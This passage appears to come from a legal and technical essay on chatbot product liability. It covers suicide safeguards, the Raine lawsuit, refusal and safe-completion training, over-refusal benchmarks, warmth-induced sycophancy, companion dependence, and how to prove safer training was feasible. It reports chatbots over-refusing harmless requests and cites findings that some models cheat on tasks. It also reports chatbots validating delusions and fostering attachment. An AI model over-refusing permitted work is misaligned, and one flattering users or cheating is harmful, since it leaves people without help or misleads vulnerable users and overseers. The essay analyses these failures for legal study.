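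Long conversations would be risky even if the model's performance didn't degrade, because small error rates add up. If a model had a 1% chance of mishandling each message from a person in danger, and the errors were independent, it would have a 95% chance of mishandling at least one of 300 messages. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a model with a lower threshold for refusing would eventually refuse almost every harmless user who talked for long enough.

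A better design would judge the conversation as a whole. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a detector that does this. It was very accurate at deciding whether a conversation contained risk, and it did no worse on conversations of 11 to 18 turns than on shorter ones, though even 18 turns is very short compared with months of daily use. It was less accurate at identifying when the risk began. Human annotators had trouble with this too. When at least two of them agreed that a conversation was risky, they picked the same starting turn only 61.3% of the time. A jury may also struggle to identify the message at which a chatbot should have stepped in.

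OpenAI has since adopted a version of this approach. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation, and adding short "safety summaries" that carry serious concerns over between conversations. In OpenAI's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

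That last result would help a plaintiff because it suggests that B is close to zero for this alternative. But OpenAI measured only preferences between answers, and some users may object to a company keeping notes on their mental state even if the answers are good. GPT-5.5's poor results a few weeks later do not contradict OpenAI's result, because the update focused on acute danger, while Peart and colleagues tested milder signs.

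### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI loosened its written instructions on self-harm twice in the year before his death. No court in the coordinated California proceeding has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgement on such cases because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

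The parents allege that from July 2022 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec. According to the complaint, the Model Spec required ChatGPT to give users discussing mental health space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources where applicable. It also allegedly required ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation".

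The parents allege that OpenAI made a second change on 12 February 2025, moving suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking "extra care in risky situations". They acknowledge that this version also said ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable" self-harm, but they argue that this safeguard could not work because OpenAI had also instructed the model to keep talking. They allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

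OpenAI, however, says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to provide self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive, empathetic language. If so, the flat refusals may have ended well before May 2024, and the Model Spec may partly have described what ChatGPT already did. The 2022 guidelines, as reproduced in the complaint, also defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it, which might not cover a teenager describing how he feels. The parents will need OpenAI's training records to show when the company changed the model's behaviour, not just its documents.

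They also compare the treatment of suicide with that of copyright. They allege that ChatGPT flatly refuses to reproduce the text of a copyrighted book. The February 2025 document kept copyrighted material on the disallowed list but required only extra care with suicide. The comparison will probably affect jurors, and it is decent evidence that OpenAI knew how to make a model refuse firmly. But a request for the full text of a named book is easy to recognise, and wrongly refusing it does little harm. Neither is true of a conversation with a suicidal teenager. The comparison therefore supports a firm rule against giving self-harm instructions much better than a rule against discussing suicide at all.

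The complaint contains two alternative designs. The first would restore the old refusal rule, which amounts to a much lower threshold for a whole subject. The second would recognise accumulated evidence of suicidal intent, urge the user to get help, alert the authorities and end the discussion. The parents allege that OpenAI's technology could already analyse whole conversations for signs of crisis, and that its moderation tool gave a self-harm risk score of 0% to the last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed that he was in immediate danger. If that is right, the fault was in the detector, because no workable threshold would have caught the photograph.

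### What a refusal does to someone in distress

The old rule would also have harmed people. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people, a mix of mental health professionals and people who used chatbots for mental health support, and interviewed 16 of them. Users described shame, anger and a sense of losing a friend when a chatbot that had been sympathetic suddenly refused to continue. One professional warned that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

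The study does not show that refusals do more harm than good overall. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, professionals rated the refusals they read about at 4.07 on average, and users rated them at 3.64. Together, the two groups judged the long-term effects to be better than the short-term ones. One man was furious with ChatGPT for telling him to seek help but later said it had done the right thing, though he lived ten minutes from a crisis centre. The sample was small, only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves, and the researchers drew their scenarios from news stories and Reddit posts that were mostly negative.

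How a chatbot words a refusal is a separate design choice from when it refuses. Users in the study preferred messages that attributed the refusal to the system's limits over messages that implied the user had done something wrong. *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to refuse in psychologically informed ways, reports higher-quality refusals but warns that badly judged ones can still worsen distress or give false reassurance.

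A chatbot can also fail people by answering them badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts concerning suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of them, depending on which collection the posts came from, while most of the others rarely refused. But on posts from a Reddit support forum, 18% to 64% of responses, depending on the model, had at least one fault, such as ignoring what the person had disclosed or giving inaccurate information.

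The researchers then gave the models labels describing the signs of suicidal thinking in each post, which is roughly what a perfect detector would supply. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts four of the eight models gave significantly more faulty responses and none gave significantly fewer. The researchers also gave the models a protocol, developed with clinicians, for acknowledging the disclosure, checking on the person's immediate safety and pointing them to support. The protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons and reduced refusals among the models that had refused most. With both the labels and the protocol, faults on the Reddit posts fell to between 2% and 3%.

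A plaintiff who proposes only a better detector has therefore left out the protocol, which is half of the design. Adding it may be inexpensive, since Goel and colleagues put the protocol in the prompt and retrained nothing. However, they had another AI model grade replies to single posts, so their results don't show whether the protocol would keep working over a long conversation or improve outcomes for people.

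### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI has also changed what it rewards in training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked for openly malicious requests but worked badly when the intention was unclear, because a model that guessed wrong would give dangerous detail or refuse someone with a good reason to ask.

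Their replacement judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model scores how safe the answer is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how helpful it is. The training system multiplies the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A helpful but seriously unsafe answer scores zero. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but scores poorly, perhaps 0.1, because it helps nobody. A response that withholds the dangerous part, explains why and offers something useful can score well on both helpfulness and safety. If its helpfulness is 0.6 and its safety is 1, it scores 0.6.

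Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with the new method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and the new version gave a third fewer clearly unsafe answers. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. An automated grader scored the new version slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, but generally rated its failures less severe.

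This is unusually direct evidence for a design claim, because it isolates a training objective and suggests that an alternative was at least as safe and more useful. Two things limit its value to the Raine family. The test prompts concerned illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and sensitive data, not self-harm. OpenAI also published the work four months after Adam died, so his parents would have to show that the company could have used it, or something like it, earlier.

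### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, with help from more than 170 clinicians, to respond better to people in distress. The company estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.15% rate still held then, about 1.35 million people a week would be having conversations with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

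OpenAI reported the improvement using two comparisons that are easy to confuse. In automated grading, the new GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released that August. On difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians instead compared the new GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

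OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so a 9% failure rate in the test does not mean that ChatGPT fails 9% of suicidal users. But the results show that further training could improve a model's behaviour considerably within a few months. A plaintiff injured by the August version could cite the results to argue that a safer design was feasible, although OpenAI would reply that it needed those months to develop the safer version.

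The figures leave out the other column of the table. OpenAI did not report alongside them how often the new model treated untroubled users as if they were at risk, so some of the gain could have come from a lower threshold and not from better detection. A post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which the Raine complaint reproduces, suggests that caution did have a price. He wrote earlier that month that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. (The Raines dispute that ChatGPT was ever restrictive.)

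The clinicians agreed with one another on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Because a product can have more than one reasonably safe design, OpenAI could use that disagreement to defend a threshold that some experts would have set lower.

### Do safer models refuse more?

A company defending its threshold will say that any safer model would have refused more harmless requests. Researchers can test this by counting models' mistakes on two sets of prompts, one harmful and one that only sounds harmful. OR-Bench supplies 600 harmful prompts and 80,000 that only sound harmful.

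The results from 2026 conflict. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of toxic ones harmfully, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and answered 29.71% harmfully. Those two models fit the company's argument, but two others do not. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata-7B had high rates of both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. Most of the models tested are small and old by 2026 standards.

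*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation among 72 models, including recent commercial ones. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. But in *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts.

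The results could conflict because some groups of models differ mainly in caution, while others differ in how well they recognise danger. When models recognise danger about equally well, the safer ones will refuse more. That pattern disappears if some models are better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. A court could not learn from either result how a particular model would have behaved with different training.

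Comparisons that start from the same model are more useful for that. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares three safety training methods on the same set of models. One reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones, and another did roughly the reverse. The third, the paper's own method, refused most harmful requests and relatively few harmless ones. Once that method was available, a company that used either of the other two could not honestly say that the trade-off left it no better choice.

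Over-refusal no longer seems to be the main difficulty for every developer. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt of its consumer chatbot. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 also seldom over-refused but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt helped again. A plaintiff could propose such instructions as a quick and inexpensive alternative design, but the claim would then be more about missing instructions than about how the company trained the model.

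## Training a model's personality

The chatbot in the heart tablets example agreed with the man and praised him for noticing. If it had given him the same bad advice in an impersonal tone, he might have ignored it. People suing OpenAI argue that ChatGPT's humanlike manner is itself dangerous, because it leads users to trust the chatbot and depend on it.

### How developers produce a persona

The most direct method is to fine-tune a model on example dialogues. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made five models warmer this way. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content, then trained the models on the rewritten replies. They instructed GPT-4o to write like someone's "closest and most supportive friend", use an inclusive "we"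 and validate the person's feelings. These instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

A developer can also reward a trait by having a second model score answers against a written description of that trait, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with values such as empathy.

Other methods leave the parameters alone. A system prompt can ask for warmth in plain words, and a memory feature can supply personal details for the model to bring up. A newer method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version that Anthropic researchers developed, called persona vectors. Starting from a written description of a trait, an automated process collects answers that show the trait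 and answers that don't, and records the activations behind each group. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

The developer adds α × v to the model's activations while it is answering. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. The developer can also use the vector to check whether fine-tuning is making a model more sycophantic before releasing it. Anthropic's researchers tried steering during fine-tuning as well, to keep the model from developing an unwanted trait.

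| Method | What the developer changes | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues | Parameters | Yes |
| Trait-based rewards | Parameters | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions | No |
| Memory | What the model is told about the user | No |
| Steering with a persona vector | Activations, while the model runs | No |

A plaintiff would rather propose changing one of the last three, because those changes are quick and cheap. But a new system prompt may only partly mask a manner produced by training, and users can sometimes get a model to stop following its instructions.

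### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues gave each model the same questions before and after the warmth training. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points.

The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the message combined a false belief with an emotion. That last condition is the closest to the man's situation, although the emotions tested were sadness, anger and happiness, not fear.

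To test whether warmth, rather than the extra training, had caused the increase in errors, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 below, so the same procedure did little or no damage when the examples were cold. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as before, except that the smallest model scored lower on one test. A company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

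The experiment is less clear about which part of warmth causes the errors. The instructions asked for validation and reassurance as well as friendliness, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that their warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too. A plaintiff would want to know, because the best alternative may be a chatbot that keeps the friendly tone and drops the validation. (Cheng and colleagues found that warm wording alone did not make people surer that they were in the right.)

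Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim's warm models had refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. They looked at whether empathy itself or the choice of training examples caused this, and wrote examples in which the user is disagreeable and the assistant stays warm while calming things down. They report that these examples reduced the problem in tests on four models. If similar examples also protected accuracy, a company could no longer argue that a warm chatbot has to make more errors.

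In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, asking for warmth in the system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects, though one model still lost up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Commercial developers may also balance warmth and accuracy better than this simple fine-tuning did, so an injured user would need evidence about the company's own model.

### Turning a companion up and down

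Dependence is harder to study than accuracy, because it takes time to develop and lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems by randomly assigning each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an open Meta model and asking them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector to make the versions, which ranged from cold and formal (−1) to strongly relationship-seeking (+1).

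On a 100-point scale, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagingness fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Developers who train on ratings of single conversations are therefore measuring this persona's appeal when it is highest.

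Attachment grew over the same month. Participants with relationship-seeking models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. The estimate was one in 11 when the relationship-seeking model was combined with personal rather than political conversations.

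This trial is close to the experiment a court would want because it assigned personas at random. It suggests that a less warm chatbot would be somewhat less enjoyable but no less helpful. Its evidence on harm is much weaker. After four weeks, the persona had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health, and a pattern in someone's ratings does not amount to a diagnosis. The participants were also drawn from the general population, so the trial provides little evidence about someone in a manic episode.

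Two of the results would complicate a plaintiff's case. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, around +0.5, and was lower at +1. Making an effusive companion less effusive could therefore make people more attached to it, so an expert would have to test the exact setting proposed. Memory also had no effect on most outcomes, though participants clearly noticed it. Families who blame ChatGPT's memory for a user's dependence will therefore need stronger evidence.

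### Humanlike traits as a defect

Two Tech Justice Law complaints, filed in San Francisco in 2026, plead the theory. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* concerns Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. Neither injury happened during the few days in April 2025 when OpenAI's most sycophantic update was live, so both claims must concern GPT-4o's ordinary personality.

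The complaints allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to imitate human feeling through phrases such as "I'm here for you", displays of empathy, and continuity between conversations. GPT-4o allegedly told Lines that their bond was "something rare, something real". When Carrier was contemplating suicide, it allegedly offered to be the person who sat with her in the darkness. Both complaints cite Sam Altman's remark that *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI, had "more than a little bit inspired" OpenAI. The remark is some evidence that the humanlike manner was deliberate, but it doesn't identify a training choice.

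The complaints are vaguer about what OpenAI should have built instead. They allege that safer designs were feasible, but the one they describe, which would automatically end conversations about suicide or self-harm, would not change the model's personality. The claim about humanlike traits would therefore be incomplete in a state that requires a reasonable alternative design.

A better alternative appears elsewhere in the *Lines* complaint. In October 2025, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT, Lines asked to speak with God. GPT-4o offered to stay with him "spiritually and emotionally" but said that it could not "impersonate a divine being". He needed this safer behaviour in March. The reply was still warm, which suggests that the model did not have to become less warm to be safer.

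*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) divides the humanlike manner into narrower traits, which are more useful for a design claim. One is attachment anxiety, where a companion acts jealous or hurt when the user spends time elsewhere. Another is the lack of any natural end to the relationship. The paper proposes possible causes for each trait, such as training for engagement, as hypotheses for others to test. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of people who use companions, provides some evidence of the first trait. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love.

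Because the trait is narrow, the remedy may be too. Knox and colleagues propose that a companion should tell a user who is going out for the evening to enjoy it, and should not act distressed when she logs off. They are less hopeful about lawsuits. Courts mostly rejected comparable claims against video game makers, often because the player's own tendencies seemed to explain the harm, and gamblers rarely succeed against casinos. Tort law also offers fewer remedies for purely emotional harm. A user who is only dependent on a chatbot and miserable about it would probably lose, but Carrier's mother and Lines can point to a death and an overdose.

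### What users gain

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a while. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the research, talking to one helped more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The comparison with the task-based assistant matters most for risk-utility analysis because it comes closest to isolating what the persona adds. In another study, texting daily with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

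Over longer periods the effects look worse, but the evidence is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive or intimate use had somewhat lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so seeing less of their friends may have led people to turn to the chatbot, rather than the reverse.

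A randomised trial avoids that problem, but it concerned a different kind of use, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some participants said that during the break they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. If that explains the result, it counts against a plaintiff who blames the persona, because a colder chatbot that answered the same questions would displace the same conversations.

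The best-known evidence that users value a warm persona is their reaction when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users called the successors "cold" and "robotic" and campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning.

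OpenAI could show a jury these posts as proof that users lose something when a chatbot is made less warm. However, many of the protesters had other complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found attachment or companionship in 402 of them, about 27%. Others complained that OpenAI had wrecked working methods they had spent months building around GPT-4o, or had given them no notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection by theme and found that 15% of posts were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and 11% were about the campaign itself. People who post under a protest hashtag are also a tiny and unrepresentative share of ChatGPT's users.

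The pain of losing a companion is a poor measure of what someone would have missed by never having one. The risk-utility test compares two designs that the company could have sold from the start. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who began with a relationship-avoiding model found it increasingly engaging over the month. Someone who had only ever used a less warm ChatGPT might have been content with it.

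### Is attachment a benefit or the harm?

The company can cite users' tears as proof that people love the product, and the plaintiff can cite the same tears as proof that the product made people dependent.

Attachment to an AI model can help or harm users, and a court that counted the attachment as well as its effects would be counting the same thing twice. If a widower chats to a companion chatbot every evening and still plays cards on Thursdays, the comfort he gains belongs in B, the benefit users would lose under the alternative. A student who stops seeing her friends has lost something, which belongs on the other side if the law compensates it at all. Attachment also raises the chance of other injuries, because a man asking about his heart tablets is more likely to believe a friend than a search engine. The research gives little reason to treat all attachment as a benefit or all of it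 as a harm. One survey summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) linked it both to greater wellbeing and to a less clear sense of self.

What users want is still evidence of what benefits them, but it is weaker evidence here than for most products. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now and also wants to quit. A companion can go further by creating some of the demand for itself, as the participants who left Kirk's trial wanting more AI companionship suggest. (People also learn to love dogs and opera through exposure, so a taste that a product has encouraged isn't worthless.)

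### A safer companion or a different product?

Courts don't let a plaintiff claim that a whole category of products is defective, so the maker of a companion app will argue that removing intimacy would turn it into a different kind of product. This is probably right for an app sold as a virtual girlfriend.

OpenAI would find it harder to argue that a less intimate ChatGPT is a different product. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A ChatGPT with less personality would still write essays and fix code. OpenAI could quote the #keep4o campaigners, who insisted that GPT-5 was no substitute for the model they had lost. But OpenAI itself had offered GPT-5 as the replacement, under the same name and in the same app, which makes the argument awkward.

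Even in a suit against a companion app, a plaintiff can challenge the character's possessiveness without challenging its intimacy, because a virtual girlfriend who acts pleased that her user is seeing his friends is still a virtual girlfriend. But Knox and colleagues acknowledge that some people deliberately choose jealous or controlling characters, often modelled on fiction. For these users, the possessiveness is part of the appeal. A court could reasonably treat a character that a user asked for differently from a default that everyone receives.

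### Protecting minors and people in distress

A company could also keep the warm persona for most users and change it only for those at greatest risk. This reduces B because fewer users lose the warmth.

Minors are the obvious group. Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month, according to Knox and colleagues. Giving under-18s a less warm persona would let adults keep what they enjoy. The change would have applied to the 14-year-old in Garcia and to Adam Raine, if the companies had known their ages, but not to Carrier or Lines.

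The other possibility is to change the persona when a user shows signs of distress. Ibrahim and colleagues' results support this, since warmth reduced accuracy most when users were sad. A developer could switch the system prompt or turn down a steering vector, without retraining. If the switch affected one user in a hundred, users as a whole would lose roughly a hundredth of what they would lose if everyone got a cooler persona, or somewhat more if distressed people value warmth more than others do.

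The switch would depend on detectors that often miss distress when it builds up slowly. It could also hurt the people it is meant to protect, because a sudden loss of warmth might feel much like the abrupt refusals that upset users in Tang and colleagues' study. A better approach would probably be to keep the tone and change what the chatbot affirms.

| Alternative | Who gives something up | Would it have applied to Carrier and Lines? |
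|---|---|---|
| Cooler persona for everyone | All users | Yes |
| Cooler persona for minors | Minors, and adults mistaken for them | No |
| Cooler persona on signs of distress | Users the detector flags | Only if the detector worked |
| Same warmth, but no endorsement of delusions or suicide | Very few users | Yes |

The last option takes the least away from users, and GPT-4o's reply to Lines in October 2025 is an example. But one good reply doesn't prove that OpenAI could have trained a model to behave that way reliably in March. In April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues still called it an open question whether training on warm but honest disagreement could preserve both warmth and accuracy. OpenAI could cite that statement against anyone injured before then.

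## Proving that a safer training process was feasible

To prove a reasonable alternative design, a plaintiff needs evidence about a different training process and the model it would have produced. In most cases, nobody has trained that model.

The man with the heart tablets proposes a reward that gives medical soundness 70% of the weight instead of half. In a state that puts the burden of proof on him, he has to show that the company could have used this weighting when it released the chatbot, and that it would have made the chatbot less likely to endorse delusions about medicine. He also has to show that the chatbot would have stayed useful, that the company could have afforded the change, and that the new model would not have created an equal danger. A chatbot that refused every medical question would not have told him that his suspicion made sense, but nurses would have lost a useful tool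 and some patients would have gone without good advice.

In a 1972 lawnmower case before the Supreme Court of California, the plaintiff's expert testified that a simple part costing less than a dollar could have prevented the injury. The manufacturer's expert replied that the suggested improvements were not feasible and that the mower already exceeded safety standards. Jurors cannot picture a differently weighted reward the way they could picture the missing part, so they will depend much more on experiments.

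Courts usually judge feasibility as of the date of sale. According to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable then, although a small minority do. A research paper shows that a method existed by the date of publication, but the method may be older. OpenAI's internal records, for example, may show that its engineers had the safe-completion method working months before the company published it.

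### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation from the same checkpoint | The effect of one training choice | Usually only the company can run it |
| The developer's other versions | That a working alternative existed, and when | Versions differ in many ways at once |
| Randomised tests on users | What real people gain and lose | Serious injuries are rare and hard to observe |
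| Rivals' products at the time | That someone could build and sell a safer chatbot | Different data, model and training |
| Small-scale replications | The direction of an effect | It may not hold for a large commercial model |
| Expert opinion alone | That a proposal is plausible | No measurement of safety or usefulness |

An ablation is an experiment that retrains or reruns a system with one component changed, to isolate that component's effect. Here, engineers would start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, taken just before reinforcement learning. They would train one copy with the 50/50 weighting and another with the 70/30 weighting, and keep everything else the same. Because they reuse the checkpoint, they don't have to repeat the weeks or months of pre-training. Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with its replacement in much this way.

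An earlier version of the same chatbot can prove that the company had a finished alternative that people were using, which an ablation cannot prove. A candidate that the company tested but never released can be nearly as good as evidence, because it existed before the release and the company may have recorded why it chose a different one. Later versions are weaker evidence. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Someone harmed by an older model could cite this finding to argue that improvement was possible, but it would not identify the change responsible or prove that anyone knew how to make it sooner.

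In a randomised test, the company assigns users to two versions by chance, so any difference in outcomes should come from the versions and not from which users chose them. This is the best evidence of usefulness, because it measures what real people do with a model. It is much less informative about injuries, because a chatbot company seldom learns that a user has ended up in intensive care, and nobody who believes a model is dangerous should assign people to it at random. The choice of measurement also matters, as OpenAI learned when it tested a sycophantic model by asking whether users liked it.

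A rival's product from the same period can show that a safer chatbot was achievable. In Peart and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 detected slowly accumulating signs of distress that GPT-5.5 mostly missed, so OpenAI could hardly argue that no chatbot could detect them. But the two models differ in far more than one training choice. The plaintiff might also need details of how the rival trained its model, which he would have to get from a company he isn't suing.

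Researchers outside the big companies usually must use small open models, as Williams and colleagues did in their work on approval ratings. Such experiments can show that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model. A plaintiff's expert could improve on this by repeating the experiment at several model sizes. If the effect holds steady or grows from 1 billion parameters to 70 billion, a company will find it harder to dismiss as a quirk of small models. An expert who runs no experiment and merely says that the weighting should have been different is in much the same position as the experts who failed in the cases about the ladder and Hardee's coffee.

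This ranking is based on how well each kind of evidence isolates a training choice, and the order would change for other disputes. If the parties disagree about whether customers would accept a safer chatbot, a rival chatbot with millions of satisfied users is better evidence than an ablated model that no customer has tried.

### What a good ablation looks like

Training depends partly on a random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models, so an expert who trains only one model with each weighting can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the weighting or from chance.

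Suppose she trains five models with each weighting, and counts how many of 1,000 test conversations end with the model endorsing a delusion. (The numbers are invented.)

| Weighting | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 38 | 52 | 45 | 61 | 49 | 49 |
| 70/30 | 31 | 44 | 27 | 40 | 33 | 35 |

On average, the 70/30 models endorse delusions 14 fewer times per 1,000 conversations than the 50/50 models. But if she had trained only one of each, and got the best 50/50 model and the worst 70/30 model, she would have seen 38 endorsements per 1,000 from the 50/50 model and 44 from the 70/30 model, and concluded that the new weighting made things worse. With all ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 3 to 25 per 1,000. This is good evidence that the new weighting helps, but how much it helps remains very uncertain.

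She should choose the tests and the scoring method before she sees any results. If she tries 20 unrelated measures of sycophancy at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect about one to show a difference even if the weighting has no effect. An expert working for one side has an obvious motive to report that one. Agreeing the plan with the other side's expert before training begins would remove most of the suspicion that she reported results selectively.

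Some of the tests should be long conversations, since ChatGPT's safeguards have tended to weaken as conversations grow. A fixed script works badly because a real user's messages depend on the chatbot's earlier replies. The expert can instead use another language model to play the user, although it may not behave much like a real, frightened patient.

The same experiment should measure usefulness, because otherwise the expert will have no evidence about B, the benefit that users would lose. She could give both sets of models ordinary work, such as drafting letters, fixing code and answering a nurse's question about doses, and ask reviewers to score the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

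Changing only one thing is hard because a reward with a narrower range has less effect relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the 70/30 reward has a narrower range, the resulting model may be less sycophantic simply because training changed it less. The expert should check how far each model has moved from the starting model and, if necessary, adjust the strength of the penalty until the distances match.

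The expert also has to start from the recipe the company used. In the earlier example, the thumbs-up signal did harm only when combined with a weakened primary signal, so an expert who added it to the old recipe would wrongly conclude that it was harmless. If she started from the company's recipe, she would find that either removing the thumbs-up signal or restoring the primary signal brings back the doctor answer, which gives the plaintiff two alternative designs.

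### Counting rare harms

A chatbot can pass a large test and still be dangerous. If the chance of harm in each conversation is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

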